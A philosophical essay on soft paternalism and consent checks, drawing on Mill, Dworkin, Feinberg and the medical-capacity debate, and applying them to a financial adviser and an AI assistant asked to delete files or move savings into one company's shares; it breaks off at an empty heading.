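# Soft paternalism and consent checks by advisers and AI assistants

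## What a consent check is and when it becomes paternalism

A consent check is a step meant to confirm that a person understands and intends what they are asking for. Surgeons run such checks before operations, and banks run them before unusual transfers. Developers of AI assistants add prompts that appear before the software deletes files or spends money. Philosophers have mostly debated consent checks as a form of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good.

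Suppose a woman tells her financial adviser, or an AI assistant with access to her accounts, to move all her savings into the shares of a single company. She is an adult, the money is hers and nobody else depends on it, so the choice is self-regarding, meaning that its risks fall on her or on others who consent to them. The adviser can carry out the instruction, refuse, or check first by asking whether she knows that the company could fail and that she could lose everything. If he checks, he then acts on her reply.

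If the adviser simply places the order, he follows his client's instruction, but it may rest on a mistake that neither of them will discover until the money is gone. If he refuses, he protects her from a possible mistake but also blocks a decision she may have been considering for a year. Checking seems a small burden by comparison, since it takes a minute of her time if she meant the instruction and may save her money if she didn't. How small the burden really is depends on the form of the check and on what the adviser is prepared to do with her answer.

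### Mill's bridge and Dworkin's definition

The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill reasoned that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

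Mill limited this permission to cases where the harm is certain. Where there is only a danger of harm, nobody except the man himself can judge whether his motive for running the risk is good enough, so the bystander should warn him and then let him go. The exceptions are children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. A single share carries only a danger of harm, and an adviser nearly always has time to talk. On Mill's account, then, the adviser should warn the client and do as she says, unless something suggests that she is in no condition to think.

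Grill (2012) points out in *Paternalism* that Mill's argument about the bridge in effect relies on what the man would agree to if he knew the facts. If that reasoning is extended to everyone who fails to foresee the full consequences of an action, which includes almost every investor, it permits far more interference than Mill would have accepted.

A definition helps to show where the interference lies. Gerald Dworkin, a philosopher who has written on the subject since the 1970s, gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting something, Z, when:

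- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does so without Y's consent;
- X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or keep it from falling, or in some other way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin's original essay, *Paternalism*, described paternalism more narrowly, as interference with the liberty of a person "being coerced". His later version also covers lying and withholding information that a person has a right to. It fits advisers better because they rarely coerce anyone but have many chances to mislead.

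Each condition matters in the savings case. A bank that holds the woman's money and will not release it plainly interferes with her. It is less clear whether an adviser who says he would rather not handle the trade interferes, because she can go elsewhere. Dworkin discusses a father who does not trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the first child's interests. The first child has no legal claim to the inheritance, and Dworkin sees no obvious interference with anyone's liberty. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that declines a trade interferes little if the user can place it herself in two minutes, but a good deal if the assistant is her only practical way into the account.

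Consent also affects whether a wait is paternalistic. If the client told her adviser last year to make her wait a week before any large move, the adviser is following her own instruction. Grill gives the example of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them in advance to ignore his pleas. Grill says it is an open and difficult question how long such an instruction binds a person who has since changed her mind.

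The welfare condition separates checks that look identical from outside, because it depends on the motive for asking. A bank that asks about risk because it fears a lawsuit is protecting itself. Mill proposed that sellers of poison ask each buyer what it was for and write down the answer, so that the register could serve as evidence against poisoners. A pharmacist who asked the same question out of worry for the buyer would have a paternalistic reason. Institutions usually have both motives. Grill reports that some philosophers therefore apply the word "paternalistic" to the reasons people give for an action rather than to the action itself.

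### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism is the view that one may interfere with a self-harming choice only if the choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism is the view that one may sometimes stop even an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. The fullest defence of the soft view came from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that the test of voluntariness should become stricter as the possible harm grows. Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) quotes Feinberg's early formula, which allows the state to prevent self-regarding harm only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when a temporary intervention is necessary to settle the matter. Feinberg was mainly concerned with the criminal law, as Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) makes clear,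 and an adviser's question interferes far less than a prison sentence. The distinction still applies to advisers, because it depends on whether the choice is the person's own.

Dworkin explains the difference between soft and hard paternalism by revising Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he does know, and wants to die, the soft paternalist must let him proceed, while a hard paternalist may keep holding him. Mill's bystander assumed the man did not want to fall, whereas Dworkin's grabs him to find out, which makes this a rough consent check.

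A soft and a hard paternalist might treat the woman with the savings the same way until she answers. If she replies that she knows the company could collapse, has thought about it for months and still wants the shares, the soft paternalist has to place the order. The hard paternalist may decline or keep asking. An adviser who would accept no answer has refused her, even if he calls it a conversation. Grill makes a similar point about theory: people who keep calling a choice involuntary only because its results look bad, regardless of the chooser's state of mind, are imposing their own standards on her. Hard antipaternalism, at the other extreme, is the view that others should leave a competent, uncoerced adult's self-regarding choice alone even if it is ill-informed or rash.

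Economists and lawyers often use "soft" paternalism to mean something else. Glaeser, in *Paternalism and Psychology*, treats "soft" and "libertarian" paternalism as the same thing and contrasts them with "hard" measures such as sin taxes and prohibitions. Libertarian paternalism uses nudges, which arrange choices so that people tend to pick what is good for them while every option stays open. Sunstein (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, replaces the two categories with a continuum, on which an intervention is harder the more it burdens the chooser.

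The same act can be soft in one sense and hard in the other. Grabbing a stranger on a bridge puts a heavy burden on him, so it is well towards the hard end of Sunstein's scale, but it is soft in Feinberg's sense if the bystander lets go once the man has shown that he understands the danger. Charging a fully informed buyer five cents to discourage her, for her own good, is about as soft as Sunstein's scale goes, but it is hard in Feinberg's sense. Feinberg's sense is more useful for consent checks, because a gentle prompt can still wear down a decision that the person has every right to make.

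### What a check can establish

An adviser who pauses over the savings order might be checking what the client wants done, whether she knows the risks, or whether her choice is free of pressure and impairment. People often treat these as one question, but the case for checking differs greatly among the three.

A clarifying question is one that the adviser asks to find out what the person wants done. "All my savings" might or might not include her pension and the money she keeps for emergencies, the company may have two classes of share, and she may have typed 100 per cent when she meant 10. Asking about these things need not be paternalistic, because the adviser is trying to do what she wants, whether or not he thinks it good for her. Until he knows which accounts she means, he also has no settled choice of hers to interfere with. This justification applies only while he is unsure what she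 wants. If he asks again after she has said "yes, the pension too", he has some other purpose, even if he calls it clarification.

Whether she knows the risks depends on what she believes. She may understand every detail of the order and still think that a large company cannot go bankrupt. Telling her that it can does not guarantee that she will believe it, since people can hear something without taking it in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, many participants in drug trials do not understand, even after an explanation in plain language, that they might receive a placebo, or that the trial is meant to produce knowledge and may not improve their own health.

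The remaining aim is to check how she came to the decision. A relative may be pressuring her, or a caller may have told her that the offer ends tonight. She may be drunk, or in the first week of a bereavement. The adviser wants to know whether someone else is controlling her choice and whether she has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Direct questions work poorly because someone under threat has a reason to deny it. It is also unclear what should count as pressure. Bioethics practitioners worry about "undue inducement", an offer so alluring that it clouds judgment, and a share tipped to rise tenfold might seem to qualify. According to the encyclopedia's entry, most philosophers who have examined the idea think that such offers make people lose the ability to reason less often than the worry assumes.

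### How much different checks impose

Checks also differ in what they demand. The table puts the main forms in rough order, from the least imposing to the most.

| Form of check | In the savings case | What it costs the client |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The adviser says that the company could fail and she could lose everything | A moment's attention |
| Question | He asks whether she knows this and wants to go ahead | An answer |
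| Repeated confirmation | He asks again before placing the order | The same answer twice, and some patience |
| Test of understanding | He asks her to explain what would happen to her money if the company failed | Effort, and perhaps embarrassment |
| Delay | He will place the order in a week if she still wants it | Time, and perhaps the price she hoped for |
| Refusal until she passes the test | He will not place the order until she explains the risk correctly | The investment itself, for as long as she fails |

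Nearly everyone accepts measures that only give people information. Mill thought the state could require a label on poison without violating liberty, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what the bottle holds. In his essay, Dworkin took the same view of laws that make lenders disclose interest rates. He thought it would stretch a point beyond good sense to say that such a law reduces a borrower's liberty to take out a loan in ignorance.

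Mill was too confident about what people wish to know, because many patients would rather not dwell on a prognosis they can do little about. Information can also steer people's choices. Sunstein gives the example of a fuel-economy label for cars. Officials could have displayed acceleration or any other feature, and by picking fuel economy they direct the buyer's attention and perhaps her aims. He counts this as a very modest form of paternalism. An adviser who lists every way a share can fall but no way it can rise steers the client similarly, but more deliberately.

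The checks further down the table introduce friction, which is effort or time added to an action without forbidding it. Mill distrusted such measures. He argued that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain differs only in degree from banning it, because every price increase is a prohibition for those who cannot pay it. Grill likewise finds no clear line between burdening an action and preventing it. For example, a week's delay amounts to a refusal for a client who wants today's price, though it is only a nuisance to one who is investing for twenty years.

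The order in the table is therefore only approximate, and a long series of confirmations could easily burden a client more than a one-hour wait. With every form above the last row, a client who keeps saying yes eventually gets her shares, but if she must pass a test and cannot, she loses the option altogether. Mill objected on similar grounds to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison, which would make it "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. A soft paternalist can still defend requiring a test, provided it measures understanding and a client who shows that she understands can go ahead.

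### Informed consent and the signed form

Medicine has the most developed account of what a consent check must find to succeed. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, report that writers on bioethics usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Their own preferred list has seven, adding the professional's recommendation and splitting consent into a decision and an authorization. In short, a competent person who has heard the relevant facts, understands them and is not under anyone's control gives permission. The relevant facts are those a reasonable patient would need in order to choose among the alternatives, not everything known about the condition.

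The savings case differs from surgery in what happens when someone has not understood a decision. A surgeon who fails to get valid consent must leave the patient's body alone, and under current practice doctors may not force treatment even on a patient who refuses it through a simple misunderstanding. An adviser who decides that the client has not validly consented stops her from doing something she wants to do with her own money, so the finding that would protect a patient from interference exposes the client to it.

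Beauchamp and Faden also distinguish two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally permits something with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from others' control. The second is approval that satisfies an institution's rules, typically a signature on a form. Either can occur without the other. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old may autonomously authorize an operation without having the legal power to consent to it, and an adult may sign a valid form that she has not understood. Doctors have confused the two. When a 1982 survey asked American physicians what informed consent meant to them, only 26 per cent mentioned patients giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most appeared to think it meant giving patients information.

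Consent checks raise two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether an adviser has good reason to delay a competent adult's own decision, even briefly, to confirm it. This calls for an argument about autonomy, and no experiment can settle it. The second is whether a check run by a bank, a hospital or a software company shows what the person understood and intended, or only that she signed, ticked or clicked.

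## Feinberg's test of whether a choice is voluntary enough

For a soft paternalist, whether an adviser has good reason to delay a competent adult's decision depends on how far the decision is her own. Feinberg developed a way to judge this in *Harm to Self* (1986, ch. 20, pp. 98–142), the third of four volumes on what a state may make criminal. He opposed hard paternalism but admitted that some laws that look paternalistic also look reasonable. He tried to show that the reasonable ones protect people from choices that are not truly theirs.

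Feinberg holds that voluntariness comes in degrees. The least voluntary events hardly count as choices, as when a blow sends someone reeling. Most choices are more voluntary than that, and the practical problem is to say how voluntary a dangerous choice must be to count as "voluntary enough", so that others have to leave it alone.

### The model of a perfectly voluntary choice

To describe the top of the scale, Feinberg collected on page 115 the defects that moral and legal rules count against a choice. A choice with none of them would meet five conditions:

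- **Competence.** The chooser is not an infant, in a coma, severely deluded or severely intellectually disabled.
- **No coercion.** Nobody is threatening the chooser or using a much stronger bargaining position to press for agreement, and no natural danger leaves only a choice of evils.
- **No manipulation.** The choice does not come from subtler influences such as subliminal messages or suggestion under hypnosis.
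- **No ignorance or mistake.** The chooser knows the circumstances and the likely consequences of each option.
- **No temporary distortion.** The chooser is not acting on impulse, tired, agitated, drunk, in pain, in the grip of a strong passion or mood, driven by a neurotic compulsion or severely short of time.

Hardly any real choice meets all five conditions. Suppose the woman who wants to put her savings into one company sends the instruction late in the evening, tired and with a headache, to get a price that expires at midnight. She may still have been planning the purchase for a year.

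Feinberg doubted that the conditions make sense together. If pain always made a choice involuntary, nobody with a headache could voluntarily take an aspirin. If every false belief about consequences did so, everyone who lost a bet would have bet involuntarily. A little tiredness can calm a person who would otherwise be too nervous to think. Judges at a diving contest have to decide within a minute. He concluded on page 117 that the list may describe an ideal with no application in the real world.

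In a 1971 paper, Feinberg set too strict a standard by borrowing Aristotle's idea of deliberate choice, which takes time, information and a clear head. So few actions meet this standard that a soft paternalist using it could interfere almost as often as a hard one. Aristotle's broader idea of voluntary action is too loose, because it covers small children, drunkards and a man who obeys a tyrant to save his family. Feinberg wanted to know whom to leave alone, not whom to praise or blame as Aristotle did, and he later concluded that no fixed degree of voluntariness would settle that.

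### A threshold that moves with the stakes

He let the threshold move instead, and on pages 118 to 123 he offered some rules of thumb for placing it.

Feinberg's main rule is that the riskier a choice is, the more voluntary it must be before others have to respect it. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, an onlooker has no right to stop him by force, though Feinberg adds that "a timely warning would be nice". If the man is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the onlooker must step in and find out whether he knows what it is. If he does know, in the fullest sense, the onlooker may no longer hold him back. The two cases are treated differently because arsenic is more dangerous, even though both men may be equally mistaken about what they are eating.

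Feinberg makes the same point about drunkenness. Suppose a very drunk man is about to jump into a shallow, icy pond that he takes for a deep, warm pool. Someone might tell him that it will be cold, but a chill is no reason to restrain him. If he is instead heading for a stream deep enough to drown in, someone should question him carefully before letting him go on. He is equally drunk in both cases, but his judgment is good enough only for the less dangerous choice.

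The standard of voluntariness depends on the probability of harm as well as its severity. Feinberg gives 20 per cent as an example of a real but low chance of serious injury, and says the standard may be lower there than at 50 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and he has no formula for deciding how voluntary a choice must be at a given probability, so two careful people could apply the rule to the same risk and set different standards.

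Feinberg also asks for more voluntariness when the harm cannot be undone. People can recover from many illnesses and make up many losses, so an onlooker who wrongly let them proceed can still help afterwards. If the harm is irrevocable, nobody can correct a mistake about whether the person chose it. Harms that are equally permanent can still differ in gravity. Feinberg thought that some deaths, though all are final, do less harm than others to the person who dies. An old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness might therefore have to meet a lower standard than a depressed young person, though the finality of death keeps the standard from dropping very far for either.

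The most demanding check in the chapter concerns a man who wants to start taking heroin. He has to know that it is addictive and that he will probably need larger and larger doses. He may know this only dimly, so Feinberg suggests that talking to advanced addicts might help. If he still wants the drug once the danger has sunk in, his choice is voluntary even by this high standard. It is hard to see how an adviser could tell whether a danger has sunk in or the client has only learned to repeat it.

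The remaining rule concerns which background to judge a choice against. Feinberg imagines a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The authorities offer to cut it to ten if he spends twelve months in a dangerous medical experiment, and he agrees. He had little real choice compared with a free person, but compared with other prisoners he chose freely unless someone drugged, threatened or deceived him. Feinberg holds that the right comparison depends on the purpose of the inquiry. An adviser faces the same problem with a client who is buying risky shares because she is deep in debt. If he counts the debt as coercion, almost none of her financial decisions will be voluntary enough.

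### Thick and thin descriptions

An action may be voluntary under some descriptions and not under others. Suppose a diner shakes arsenic over his food because someone has switched the labels on the jars. He voluntarily moves his arm, shakes the jar and, as he believes, adds salt, but he does not voluntarily poison himself at all. On page 129 Feinberg calls a description thin if it leaves out such consequences and thick if it includes them. He thinks people deciding whether to interfere should go by a thick description, which here mentions the poison. They have to interrupt the harmless action too, since the only way to keep the man from poisoning his food is to stop him shaking the jar.

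Computer users can face the same gap when they delete files. If a man clears a folder to free some space, wrongly believing there is a backup, he voluntarily clears the folder but does not voluntarily destroy the only copy of his work. A warning that no other copy exists would help him more than a message asking whether he really wants to delete 3,000 files, because he already knows he is deleting 3,000 files.

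A description can also be too thick. Feinberg's example (p. 284) is Betty, who marries John expecting a long and prosperous life together. He develops a drinking problem, loses his job and dies of cancer within five years. Betty did not voluntarily marry a man who would be dead in five years, but it would be absurd to conclude that the marriage was never valid. Someone checking a risky choice should therefore include the danger in the description, but not the eventual outcome. An investor needs to know that the shares she is buying could become worthless. She cannot know that they will, and if they do, her purchase was still voluntary.

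### The presumption of nonvoluntariness

Sometimes the type of action is itself a reason to stop someone and check. People rarely eat arsenic or swim in badly polluted water, and when they do, it is more likely to be by accident than by choice. An onlooker who knows nothing else may therefore assume a mistake. Feinberg reads Mill's case of the unsafe bridge the same way. In his own example, on page 125, John Doe is about to chop off his hand with an axe, and anyone may use force to stop him because hardly anybody would do that voluntarily.

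Evidence can overturn the presumption. Feinberg imagines an official tribunal for such cases, but he thinks that requiring Doe to prove he is calm, competent and free would be "a dubious compliment" to his autonomy. Instead, the tribunal should investigate the facts itself and treat Doe's testimony as part of the evidence. Doe can help his case by giving a reason, even a bad one, if it is relevant and makes the act easier to understand.

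This protects Doe less than it seems to. Feinberg also says that evidence from some source must overturn the presumption before Doe can go ahead, so if nobody finds any, Doe is stopped. A tribunal with witnesses and medical records might well find some. An adviser usually has only the client's word, so the client has to rebut the presumption herself, whatever the theory requires. The adviser can still accept a plain statement that she knows the risk and wants to proceed, without making her argue for it.

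The presumption that a choice is not voluntary justifies stopping the person and looking more carefully at the evidence. The stakes determine how voluntary the choice has to be, and the presumption alone does not make that standard stricter. Feinberg thought few kinds of action support a clear presumption. His examples are some extreme forms of self-injury that psychiatrists associate with psychosis, and ordinary mistakes such as mistaking poison for salt.

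He did not include suicide, arguing on page 127 that people end their lives for so many different reasons that knowing only what a person intends gives no ground for presuming anything about how voluntary the decision is. He still thought that others may step in and investigate, because death is grave and permanent. Those who stop a person considering suicide are therefore supposed to begin with an open mind, whereas those who stop Doe already have reason to expect that something is wrong with him.

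### Unwise choices that are still the person's own

Feinberg insists that the test is whether the choice is really the person's, not whether it is wise. He separates irrational choices from unreasonable ones. An irrational choice, in his main sense, comes from a serious failure of the ability to think, as in a person with delusions. Competent people make unreasonable choices all the time. He thought it unreasonable to smoke or to leave a seat belt unfastened, but he accepted that thousands of rational people disagreed.

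One reason for the restriction is that outsiders can assess only part of a risk. Feinberg lists what a person should weigh (p. 102): how probable the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the action is to achieve its goal, how much the goal matters, and whether there is a safer route. An expert can often help with estimating the probabilities and finding a safer route, but cannot say how much it matters to someone to climb Everest, or to give up two years' income to write a novel. An adviser who demands more proof of voluntariness because he thinks the goal is not worth the danger is substituting his own values for those of the person choosing.

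An adviser may properly tell a client about a safer alternative she doesn't know of. Until she learns of it, her choice of the riskier course is less voluntary than it seemed, and if the danger is great, her choice may not be voluntary enough. Once told, she may well change her mind and thank him. But she may also prefer the riskier course for its own sake, and Feinberg says that such a considered preference must stand even if she cannot explain it further (pp. 119–120).

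Feinberg allows an exception for a preference so bizarre that it suggests general irrationality. A determined adviser could stretch this exception to cover any choice the adviser disliked, but Feinberg limits it on page 133. He points out that it would be circular to treat a strange choice as proof of illness and then use the illness to dismiss the choice, so there has to be other evidence that the person is ill.

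Feinberg applies the test to a Mr Roe, who asks his doctor for a drug that will damage his health. In one version, Roe says he wants to harm himself. Feinberg thinks this is odd enough to investigate, but if the doctor finds no sign of illness and nobody else needs protection, the state has no further reason to stop Roe. In another version, Roe says the pleasure is worth the damage. Feinberg thinks this case separates paternalists from liberals, and he would let Roe have the drug if the danger were like that of smoking. If the drug gave an hour of mild euphoria followed by a violent death, Feinberg would again suspect that something was wrong.

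Feinberg's proposals for motorcyclists show how much checking he would accept. Before granting a licence, the state could make riders take a safety course with films of collisions, interviews with victims and figures on the value of helmets, and then pass a simple written test. After that, nobody could plausibly say that riders who went without helmets did not understand the danger. He left open whether the distress their injuries cause others might justify a helmet law, but he would not defend one on the ground that their choice to ride without a helmet is not voluntary enough.

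### Three requests to an assistant

Feinberg gives no checklist, but an adviser or the designer of an AI assistant could put his remarks together as a procedure:

1. Describe what the request will bring about, including any harm that the person may not have noticed.
2. Estimate how grave, how likely and how permanent the harm would be.
3. Consider whether people usually mean such a request, and whether anything in this case suggests a mistake, pressure or impairment.
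4. If there is reason to check, tell the person what she may not know, mention any safer way to the same goal, and ask whether she wants to go ahead.
5. Act on her answer, unless it reveals a mistake or there is separate evidence of pressure or impairment.

Suppose a user first asks her AI assistant to delete a duplicate file. If the two copies are identical, the worst outcome is that she deletes the one she meant to keep and has to use the other. This mistake is about as minor as the one with the cherry jam, so the assistant should delete the file and perhaps mention where the remaining copy is. It can compare the two files without asking her. If one contains a month of newer work, they aren't duplicates, and the assistant should tell her.

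Next she asks it to delete a folder of family photographs because her disk is full. The folder holds the only copy of twenty years of pictures, and deletion will be permanent. The stakes alone would justify a question, but it is also reasonable to presume a mistake, because people who delete their only photographs to save space have probably forgotten that there is no backup. The assistant should tell her that this is the only copy, offer to move it to another drive, and ask what she wants. If she replies that she knows and wants the pictures gone, it should delete them without requiring her to explain that they remind her of a marriage she would rather forget.

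The assistant might avoid the question by moving the folder to a bin, where she can restore it for thirty days. She could then reverse a mistake, so a less voluntary request would be enough. This works if she only wants the space and the bin is on another disk. If she wants the photographs destroyed, keeping them without telling her would override her decision while appearing to carry it out. If the photographs also belong to her former husband or her children, the choice is not purely self-regarding, and the assistant would have to consider their interests too.

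Finally, she asks it to move all her savings into the shares of one company. The possible loss is grave. She can sell the shares later, but only for what they are then worth, so the decision is partly reversible at first and irreversible once the company has collapsed. The request itself gives little reason to presume that her choice is voluntary or that it isn't, since it could come from ignorance, loyalty to an employer, a tip or a settled taste for risk. As with suicide, the reason for checking is what she stands to lose, though far less is at stake here.

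Feinberg's discussion of speculation on pages 277 and 278 shows what the assistant needs to find out. A buyer who hopes the price will rise and then sells at a loss took the risk voluntarily, since otherwise every losing gambler would be a victim of theft. Her choice is less voluntary if she does not know that she is taking a risk, does not understand why it is one, or does not appreciate how serious it is. So the assistant should say that she could lose all her savings if the company fails, and that a fund holding many companies would spread the risk. If she mentions that a stranger rang an hour ago and told her to hurry, the assistant has evidence of manipulation and should look further. If she says that she doesn't believe the company can fail, the problem is harder, and Feinberg and the philosopher Richard Arneson disagreed about it.

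But she may say that she understands and would rather have a chance of being rich than a comfortable pension. Spreading one's investments is part of the economist's picture of a rational person, which Feinberg describes on page 107. Two pages later he defends people who reject that picture because they genuinely prefer excitement to security. Her answer shows that she is one of them, so under his theory the assistant can no longer justify holding back the order for her own good.

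### From the criminal law to a private adviser

Feinberg was asking what the state may punish, so only part of his answer applies directly to a private adviser. The permission to pause does apply, because on pages 14 and 15 he describes soft paternalism as a principle that allows private people as well as officials to interfere, and under which lawmakers should not punish them for it. If a passer-by may seize John Doe's arm, an adviser may surely hold an order for a minute to ask a question.

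It is less clear what the adviser must do once the client has given a satisfactory answer. A state that decides not to forbid something can leave the person alone, but an adviser has to act for the client to get what she wants. Feinberg explains on pages 178 and 179 that a request gives the other person permission, which cancels a duty not to do the thing but does not create a duty to do it. The client's informed "yes" therefore permits the adviser to place the order. Any obligation to place it has to come from somewhere else, such as his contract, the rules of his profession or, for an AI assistant, its developer's promises to users. An adviser who has agreed to carry out the client's instructions cannot break that agreement for her own good, but one who has promised nothing might decline because he does not want to take part in the deal.

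Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* notes a related gap in Feinberg, who does not seem to commit himself on whether a private person may ever act for paternalistic reasons. In the paper's example, someone exaggerates the dangers of smoking to keep a woman called Sally from smoking. An adviser would be doing much the same if, to frighten a client, he said a company was twice as likely to collapse as it really was. Feinberg's list of defects gives at least one argument against the adviser, because a choice based on false information is less voluntary, and he would be reducing the voluntariness he was supposed to check.

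Feinberg says on pages 177 and 178 that a client's permission does not free the adviser from all moral responsibility, since a person can exploit someone's foolishness without violating her rights. An adviser who earns a commission on the shares has reason to consider whether he is exploiting the client before he treats a quick "yes" as sufficient. But it would be unfair to blame him for pressure on the client that he had no way of discovering.

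The burden of checking needs a separate argument. Most people will never see a stranger pour arsenic on his eggs, but an AI assistant may handle dozens of requests a day for the same user, and the rules of thumb don't factor in how tiresome a series of reasonable questions can be. Feinberg notes the expense and unreliability of testing consent case by case when he discusses legislation (p. 174), but he does not build them into the threshold. The assistant also has far less evidence than his imagined tribunal. It often has only a single typed sentence, and a user who is drunk or has someone standing over her can type "yes" as easily as anyone else.

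## The objection that stricter tests for riskier choices judge the choice itself

Suppose two clients give their adviser equally vague accounts of what happens to shares when a company fails. One wants to invest fifty pounds, the other all her savings. If the standard of voluntariness rises with the possible harm, the adviser may place the first order and hold the second. The second client could object that he accepted the same gaps in the first client's understanding, and that he made the test hard enough for her to fail because he dislikes her choice.

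The main objection to Feinberg's sliding threshold is that someone who can raise the standard at will could stop a voluntary choice for the chooser's own good and report that it was never voluntary. A hard paternalist would stop the same choice but admit that it was voluntary.

Feinberg (p. 137) discusses an argument of this kind by the philosopher C. Edwin Harris, who defended compulsory motorcycle helmets as protection for riders against their own "foolhardiness, lack of sufficient forethought, and lack of discipline". Harris claimed that riders with these faults fall well short of a fully voluntary choice, and he did not call his position hard paternalism. Feinberg answered that foolhardiness need not be any more involuntary than other faults for which people take the blame. He also cites a legal brief about Gary Gilmore, a convicted murderer who declined to appeal against his death sentence.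 The brief used that decision as evidence that Gilmore was unfit to make it, arguing that he was in effect choosing suicide and that most psychiatrists regard the impulse to suicide as a form of mental illness.

Feinberg admits on page 119 that his rule may look like a compromise with hard paternalism. He replies that a soft paternalist wants to prevent only the harm that people have not truly chosen to risk. The stakes matter because they determine how much damage a mistake about voluntariness would do. Such a mistake would do almost no damage in the cherry jam case but would lead to an accidental death in the arsenic case.

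A simple formula, not Feinberg's own, expresses the reply. Let *p* be the adviser's confidence that the client's choice is voluntary enough. If he lets an involuntary choice through, she suffers an unchosen harm, *H*. If he stops a voluntary one, she suffers the loss of being overridden, *W*. Letting her go ahead does less expected damage when (1 − *p*)*H* is smaller than *pW*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *W*). If the two losses are equal, he need only think it more likely than not that her choice is voluntary enough. If the harm is nine times as bad as being overridden, he should be at least 90 per cent sure.

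### Who decides what counts as harm

An adviser's disapproval of the client's goal can still affect the test, although the formula seems to answer the objection by containing no term for whether the goal is worth the risk. Somebody has to supply *H* and *W*, and a disapproving adviser can distort either. If he thinks the shares are a silly thing to want, he will assume that she loses little by not getting them. *W* then shrinks towards zero and the confidence he demands rises towards certainty, perhaps without his noticing that his disapproval has made the test stricter.

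*H* is open to the same abuse. Feinberg concedes on page 128 that the word "harm" can hide a value judgment. He imagines a mystic whose drug-induced trances damage his liver, and who sees physical health as a distraction from what he cares about. Feinberg thinks the law may have to treat this man like everyone else because laws are general, though he would like a special board to hear such cases where practical. An adviser has less excuse for treating a client like everyone else, because he deals with one client at a time and can ask her what she would mind losing.

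Feinberg's reply therefore works only if the evaluator measures both losses by the chooser's values. An adviser can't always do this. If he suspects that the client is drunk or under pressure, he has as much reason to doubt her when she says she wouldn't mind being poor as when she tells him to buy the shares. He then has to rely on what most people would mind losing. This is a sensible default for money, health and continued life, but it gives the least protection to people with unusual values, whose choices are also the most likely to arouse suspicion.

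### The same dispute over medical capacity

Doctors face this problem when a patient refuses treatment and they doubt her capacity to decide. In the 1980s the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a risk-relative standard of capacity, one that becomes stricter as the stakes rise. They held that any test of capacity balances letting patients decide for themselves against protecting them from harm, so how strict the test should be depends partly on how much harm the patient's choice would do.

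Under Buchanan and Brock's standard, a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, although she needs the same facts for either answer. Suppose a confused patient with appendicitis can explain that surgeons want to remove her appendix and that she might die if they don't, but little more. Accepting is safer, so she can consent by meeting a low standard. To refuse, she has to meet a high one, which she may fail. Buchanan and Brock accepted this result, but the philosopher Mark Wicclair thought it counted against their view. It is hard to see what her consent added if the doctors would have ignored a refusal.

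*Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* agrees with Wicclair on this point but denies that it rules out every risk-relative standard. The patient's task is always to choose between options, in this case surgery and no surgery, so her authority can't be split into a power to accept and a power to refuse. But because one option is dangerous, the choice may still require more competence than a choice between two harmless ones. On this version, the stricter standard applies whether she accepts or refuses surgery. If she accepts but fails the test, someone else has to authorize the operation. She gets the same treatment either way, so in practice doctors have little reason to test a patient who agrees with them.

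In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a study based on interviews in three jurisdictions with psychiatrists who assess patients in general hospitals, several said that a higher risk raised the threshold for capacity. In one case, an assessor found that a woman with anorexia nervosa and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. A lower risk of choking is not evidence of how well a patient can think, though the new estimate of risk may not explain the whole change, because different people made the two assessments.

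Bioethicists are almost evenly split on whether the threshold for decision-making capacity should vary with risk. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that took a side and found 22 in favour. Most of the supporting arguments rested on the idea's intuitive appeal and practical merits, while many of the opposing ones reflected a fear of paternalism. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends a variable threshold on more theoretical grounds, treating competence as the test of who gets to decide. A single threshold works badly as such a test, because one high enough for open-heart surgery will stop many people from making everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch.

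Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022), in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, reject stricter tests for riskier choices altogether. Defending an earlier argument against a critic named Gray, they argue that risk and difficulty are separate scales, and that competence means coping with a decision's difficulty. A dangerous decision can be simple, such as refusing a transfusion that would certainly save the patient's life, while a harmless one, such as choosing between two similar pension funds, can be very complicated. They see no rational way to convert a position on the scale of risk into a required position on the scale of difficulty, which is also a problem for Feinberg's sliding threshold.

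Pickering and Newton-Howes do think harm is relevant, however. With Young, they discussed C, a woman whom an English court found competent to refuse dialysis in 2015. They thought the court's reasoning left possible harms out of the assessment of competence, and they argued that risk has a role in judging whether a person's capacity is sufficient. That is hard to reconcile with their charge of nonsense unless risk can affect the judgment without changing the standard, as it could by changing how much evidence an assessor needs.

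### A higher standard or stronger evidence

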